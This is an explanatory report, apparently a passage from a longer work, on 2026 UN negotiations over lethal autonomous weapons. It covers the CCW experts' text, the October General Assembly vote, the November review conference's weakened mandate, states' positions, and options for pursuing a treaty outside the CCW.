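The transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explaining his cuts to a draft he had written and delegations had revised over two and a half years. He circulated the shorter version on 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left. He had removed one paragraph entirely because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against further cuts, but delegations made more the next day and adopted the text by consensus that evening.

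A week later, In den Bosch summarised the result at a meeting to prepare the November review conference, according to a machine-made transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and affirms that the laws of war apply to it. It requires control and human judgement so that armies can comply with those laws, although the control may be indirect. It also includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its likely effects. The Red Cross says the text also affirms that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

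The most difficult issue was how to describe the weapons. The UN's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, covered weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Some states wanted the final version to cover weapons based on what they were designed to do. A UN transcript shows that on the last day, in den Bosch stated for the record that only a weapon's capability counts. If design counted instead, a state could exempt a drone by describing its autonomous mode as a backup.

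He also explained how the text treats targets that people have chosen. If an officer identifies five tanks at a crossroads and sends drones to destroy them, the drones seem to fall outside the description because the officer has chosen the group. If the order is to destroy any tank in the valley, the description covers the drones because they choose the targets. Other cases remain unclear, such as South's drones from the earlier example. They wait for an operator when they run program A, but a technician can load program B in ten minutes, so states could disagree about whether a drone running A is already "capable" of attacking by itself.

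To get consensus, the experts left out a good deal that earlier drafts had contained:

- Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted the loss of requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace what they did.
- Norway also missed a rule that a person must authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets.
- France and Ireland wanted states to repeat their legal review of a weapon after modifying it.
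- The Red Cross said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support but had not survived. The text also does not ban weapons that target people.

Governments disagree even about what the remaining text means. France thinks it keeps the approach of prohibiting some weapons and regulating others, while Cuba says it no longer does. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye declared that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard. It added that the text should be neither a step towards a treaty nor the basis for one. A week later, Austria called the text a basis for negotiating a protocol.

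Austria had foreseen part of this problem. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, it warned in 2025 that a poor definition adopted to reach consensus could damage the subject for decades, while the United States thought the group could have both quality and consensus.

The talks have nonetheless changed some positions. The United States, which once objected to references to human control, now praises the paragraphs on it as a critical advance. Russia also calls human control important, but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. Both governments have therefore accepted the principle, but not a common rule on what their commanders must do.

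### What governments wanted next

At the same preparatory meeting, states explained what they wanted from the review conference.

| State | View of new rules | Next step it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law applies fully, and there is no convincing case for further limits | A forum for discussion |
| United States | States should first work out how existing law applies | A mandate of several years, with more meetings and voluntary exchanges of national practice |
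| China | Supports developing rules within the CCW | Any mandate that all members accept |
| India | Rules must not hold back research or stigmatise the technology | Enough time to go on deliberating |
| Israel | The September text does not settle what form an instrument should take | More discussion in the CCW |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and others | The weapons are spreading and need specific prohibitions and limits | Negotiations on a protocol |

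Russia also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm of war. India said that states "inhabit different security realities", which roughly means that some have more dangerous neighbours than others.

The argument that existing law suffices is stronger than campaigners usually admit. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks and require commanders to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. But if a commander wants to send a drone to hunt for tanks over a town for six hours, existing law neither sets a time limit nor specifies what the commander must know about the drone's software. Russia and the United States would leave such judgements to each state. Supporters of a treaty want a common limit, partly because they doubt that every army will judge honestly. In den Bosch told Reuters that others see a gap in accountability, because the law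 places duties on people and states rather than on machines (Al-Monitor, 2026).

China's position is the hardest to interpret. It has spoken in favour of new rules for years, but in 2022 it defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. For example, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched. China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is known to be building.

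Singapore took a middle position. It shares the aim of binding rules but thinks a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to build the weapons. Panama drew the opposite lesson from the deadlock and wanted to cut the meetings to five days a year at most if the conference only renewed the old mandate.

### The October vote

In October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 states voted in favour, a figure the Red Cross also gives. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained.

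The number in favour has hardly changed since the committee's first resolution on these weapons, which 164 states supported in 2023. Stop Killer Robots counts 161 votes for the 2024 resolution. The early resolutions mostly asked for reports and consultations, so about as many states now support a stronger demand. However, the United States, the most important military power to have supported the resolutions, voted for the first two and against the last two.

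### The conference of 16–21 November

Governments arrived in Geneva with very different timetables. Ireland and 49 other states had called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, and the Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* describes a paper of 4 November in which the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument.

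On the first morning Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. This blocked the agenda, which members must also adopt by consensus. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas*, Russia complained of the EU's "irresponsible behaviour" while promising the conference president its constructive support. Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia had earlier used the same tactic to force that year's annual meeting into an informal format.

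Infocom reports that, according to diplomats, the objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled and much of the work moving behind closed doors. The dispute over who could attend also prevented members from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, although nobody was proposing to change these rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted this because conflicts and civilian casualties are increasing.

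Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for a foundation that supports a treaty, traced how the wording changed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
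| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

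The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and reports rumours at the talks that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans had sought a text that everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible, because the United States wanted a weak agreement and Russia may have been willing to leave without one.

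The positions of France and Germany are also unclear. The Guardian lists them, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, yet France and Germany had both joined the October call for a negotiating mandate. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* helps explain France's position. It reports that France was seeking support for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, which a journalist could describe as support for a treaty or as resistance to one.

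The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the hours spent on it suggest. With either word, the experts would have needed consensus and had no obligation to finish. The loss of the reference to prohibitions and restrictions is more serious, because in 2028 Russia can argue that a list of voluntary good practices fulfils the mandate, and supporters of a treaty will have nothing in the mandate's wording to contradict that.

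The mandates have still shifted somewhat. Members asked for "possible measures" in 2021, "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. In the model's terms, the ceiling has risen a little, but this took five years, during which the weapons reached the battlefield.

### Three readings of the result

| Reading | Who holds it | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Conference president Julien Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu | Members will now write an instrument within a fixed time, and it could still be binding |
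| Missed chance | The Red Cross and campaigners | Most states were ready to negotiate binding rules, and delay puts civilians at risk |
| Existing law suffices | Russia, the United States and other opponents of a treaty | States should apply the law they have before writing more |

Thöni, a Swiss diplomat, said the agreement showed that diplomacy could produce results in a deeply divided world. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement", according to A News, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. That assessment seems fair, since the 2021 conference achieved less in a calmer year.

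The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result an "empty agreement". More than 95 countries had spoken in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' count in A News. But a negotiating mandate would not have removed the veto, and Russia could still have blocked every draft until 2028.

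Those who think existing law is enough got most of what they wanted, but two of them, Russia and the United States, have now agreed to help write a document on weapons that, by their own argument, need no new rules. This will be progress if the reluctant powers accept a document that requires, say, a time limit or a person's approval before a weapon changes its targets. If it only restates the laws of war, the critics will have been right about the consensus rule.

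### Talks outside the CCW

The CCW deals only with weapons, and its September text would not cover a program that suggests targets for an officer to approve. Three other sets of talks cover military AI more broadly, and none requires consensus among all the great powers.

| Talks | Participation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | 159 states in favour, only Russia and North Korea against | A report on states' views, followed by further discussion |
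| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states endorsed the outcome, including the United States and China | A short call to action |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | 61 states endorsed it, including the United States but not China | A "blueprint" that includes human control over nuclear weapons |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending endorsed it, but neither the United States nor China | Twenty principles on oversight, testing and responsibility |
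| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including Britain, France and Israel but not China, India or Russia | Voluntary measures promoted by the United States |

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the Assembly resolution and started the REAIM summits, whose name stands for "responsible AI in the military domain". The resolution covers every military use of AI, but it mainly asks states to exchange views. The summits include companies and researchers as well as governments, though the organisers did not invite Russia, and they have produced more specific advice than the resolution.

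The United States launched the Political Declaration at the first summit. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use AI, test systems for defined purposes and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Nobody checks whether they keep these promises. An early version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that request before inviting others to join.

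China left the REAIM consensus in 2024 and the United States left in 2026, even though these texts are not binding and no state could veto them. Some delegates in A Coruña linked the low number of signatures to tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted responsible limits but feared falling behind its adversaries.

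This weakens the case against the consensus rule. If the veto were the main obstacle, forums without one should have produced stronger commitments from the same states. Instead, they have produced voluntary principles that the leading powers accept or drop as their policies change. The CCW is also the only one of these forums in which Russia has agreed to a detailed text, perhaps because a veto let it remove whatever it disliked. That power makes the rule attractive to states but also weakens the resulting text.

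### Moving to another forum

After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to work on it outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. Willing governments could hold their own conference or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. They could then include the rules the experts dropped in September, such as a ban on unpredictable weapons, and admit the observers Russia tried to keep out.

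They might also stay inside the CCW and use its Article 8, under which a majority of members can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. Panama suggested looking at this in September, and Stop Killer Robots notes that every state could attend, including those outside the convention. But this route may not avoid the veto, because Article 8 provides for such a conference to agree on protocols "with the full participation of all States represented", and Russia would probably argue that this means consensus.

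Two earlier treaties moved to the UN General Assembly after states blocked them in forums that require consensus. In 1996 India blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament. Australia then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The treaty has never come into force, because 44 listed countries, including India, must all ratify it first, but since 1998 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear bomb. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, and the Assembly adopted it within a week. China abstained but joined seven years later. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

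These cases show that a few opponents cannot stop a majority from making a treaty. But in both, the text was nearly finished before the move, and most of the great powers had helped to write it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would start with much less agreement among the great powers, so it might resemble the 2017 nuclear ban, which nuclear-armed states ignore.

It is also uncertain how many governments would leave. According to Ireland, a majority of CCW members called in September for negotiations based on the experts' text, through joint statements by Brazil for 47 states and Algeria for the African members. But they wanted to negotiate within the CCW. South Africa wants a treaty but warned that moving the subject to a competing forum would deepen divisions. India and South Korea also oppose parallel talks. China might attend as an observer, but it would have less reason to accept limits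 if the United States and Russia were absent.

Even so, the possibility of leaving the CCW talks could help those who stay. In the model, the reluctant power accepted no text above strength 4 because the alternative was no agreement. Suppose instead that failure in the CCW would lead to a separate treaty, which this power would dislike as much as a CCW text of strength 6 because others would write the rules and try to shame it for breaking them. It would then accept any CCW text up to strength 6.

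Some evidence suggests the threat would matter. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the weapons in another forum would be counterproductive, and India warned against creating a parallel set of rules. Governments that expected to ignore an outside treaty would have less reason to object to one. But the threat works only if Russia and the United States believe enough states would carry it out. If a small group left in 2027 and wrote a treaty with few members, both countries would see that they had little to fear.

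Supporters of a treaty could draft a text outside the CCW while the experts meet in Geneva. Small delegations would struggle to staff two sets of talks, and Russia could cite the talks outside the CCW as a reason to stop cooperating. But the draft would give governments a finished alternative to compare with whatever the experts recommend in 2028.
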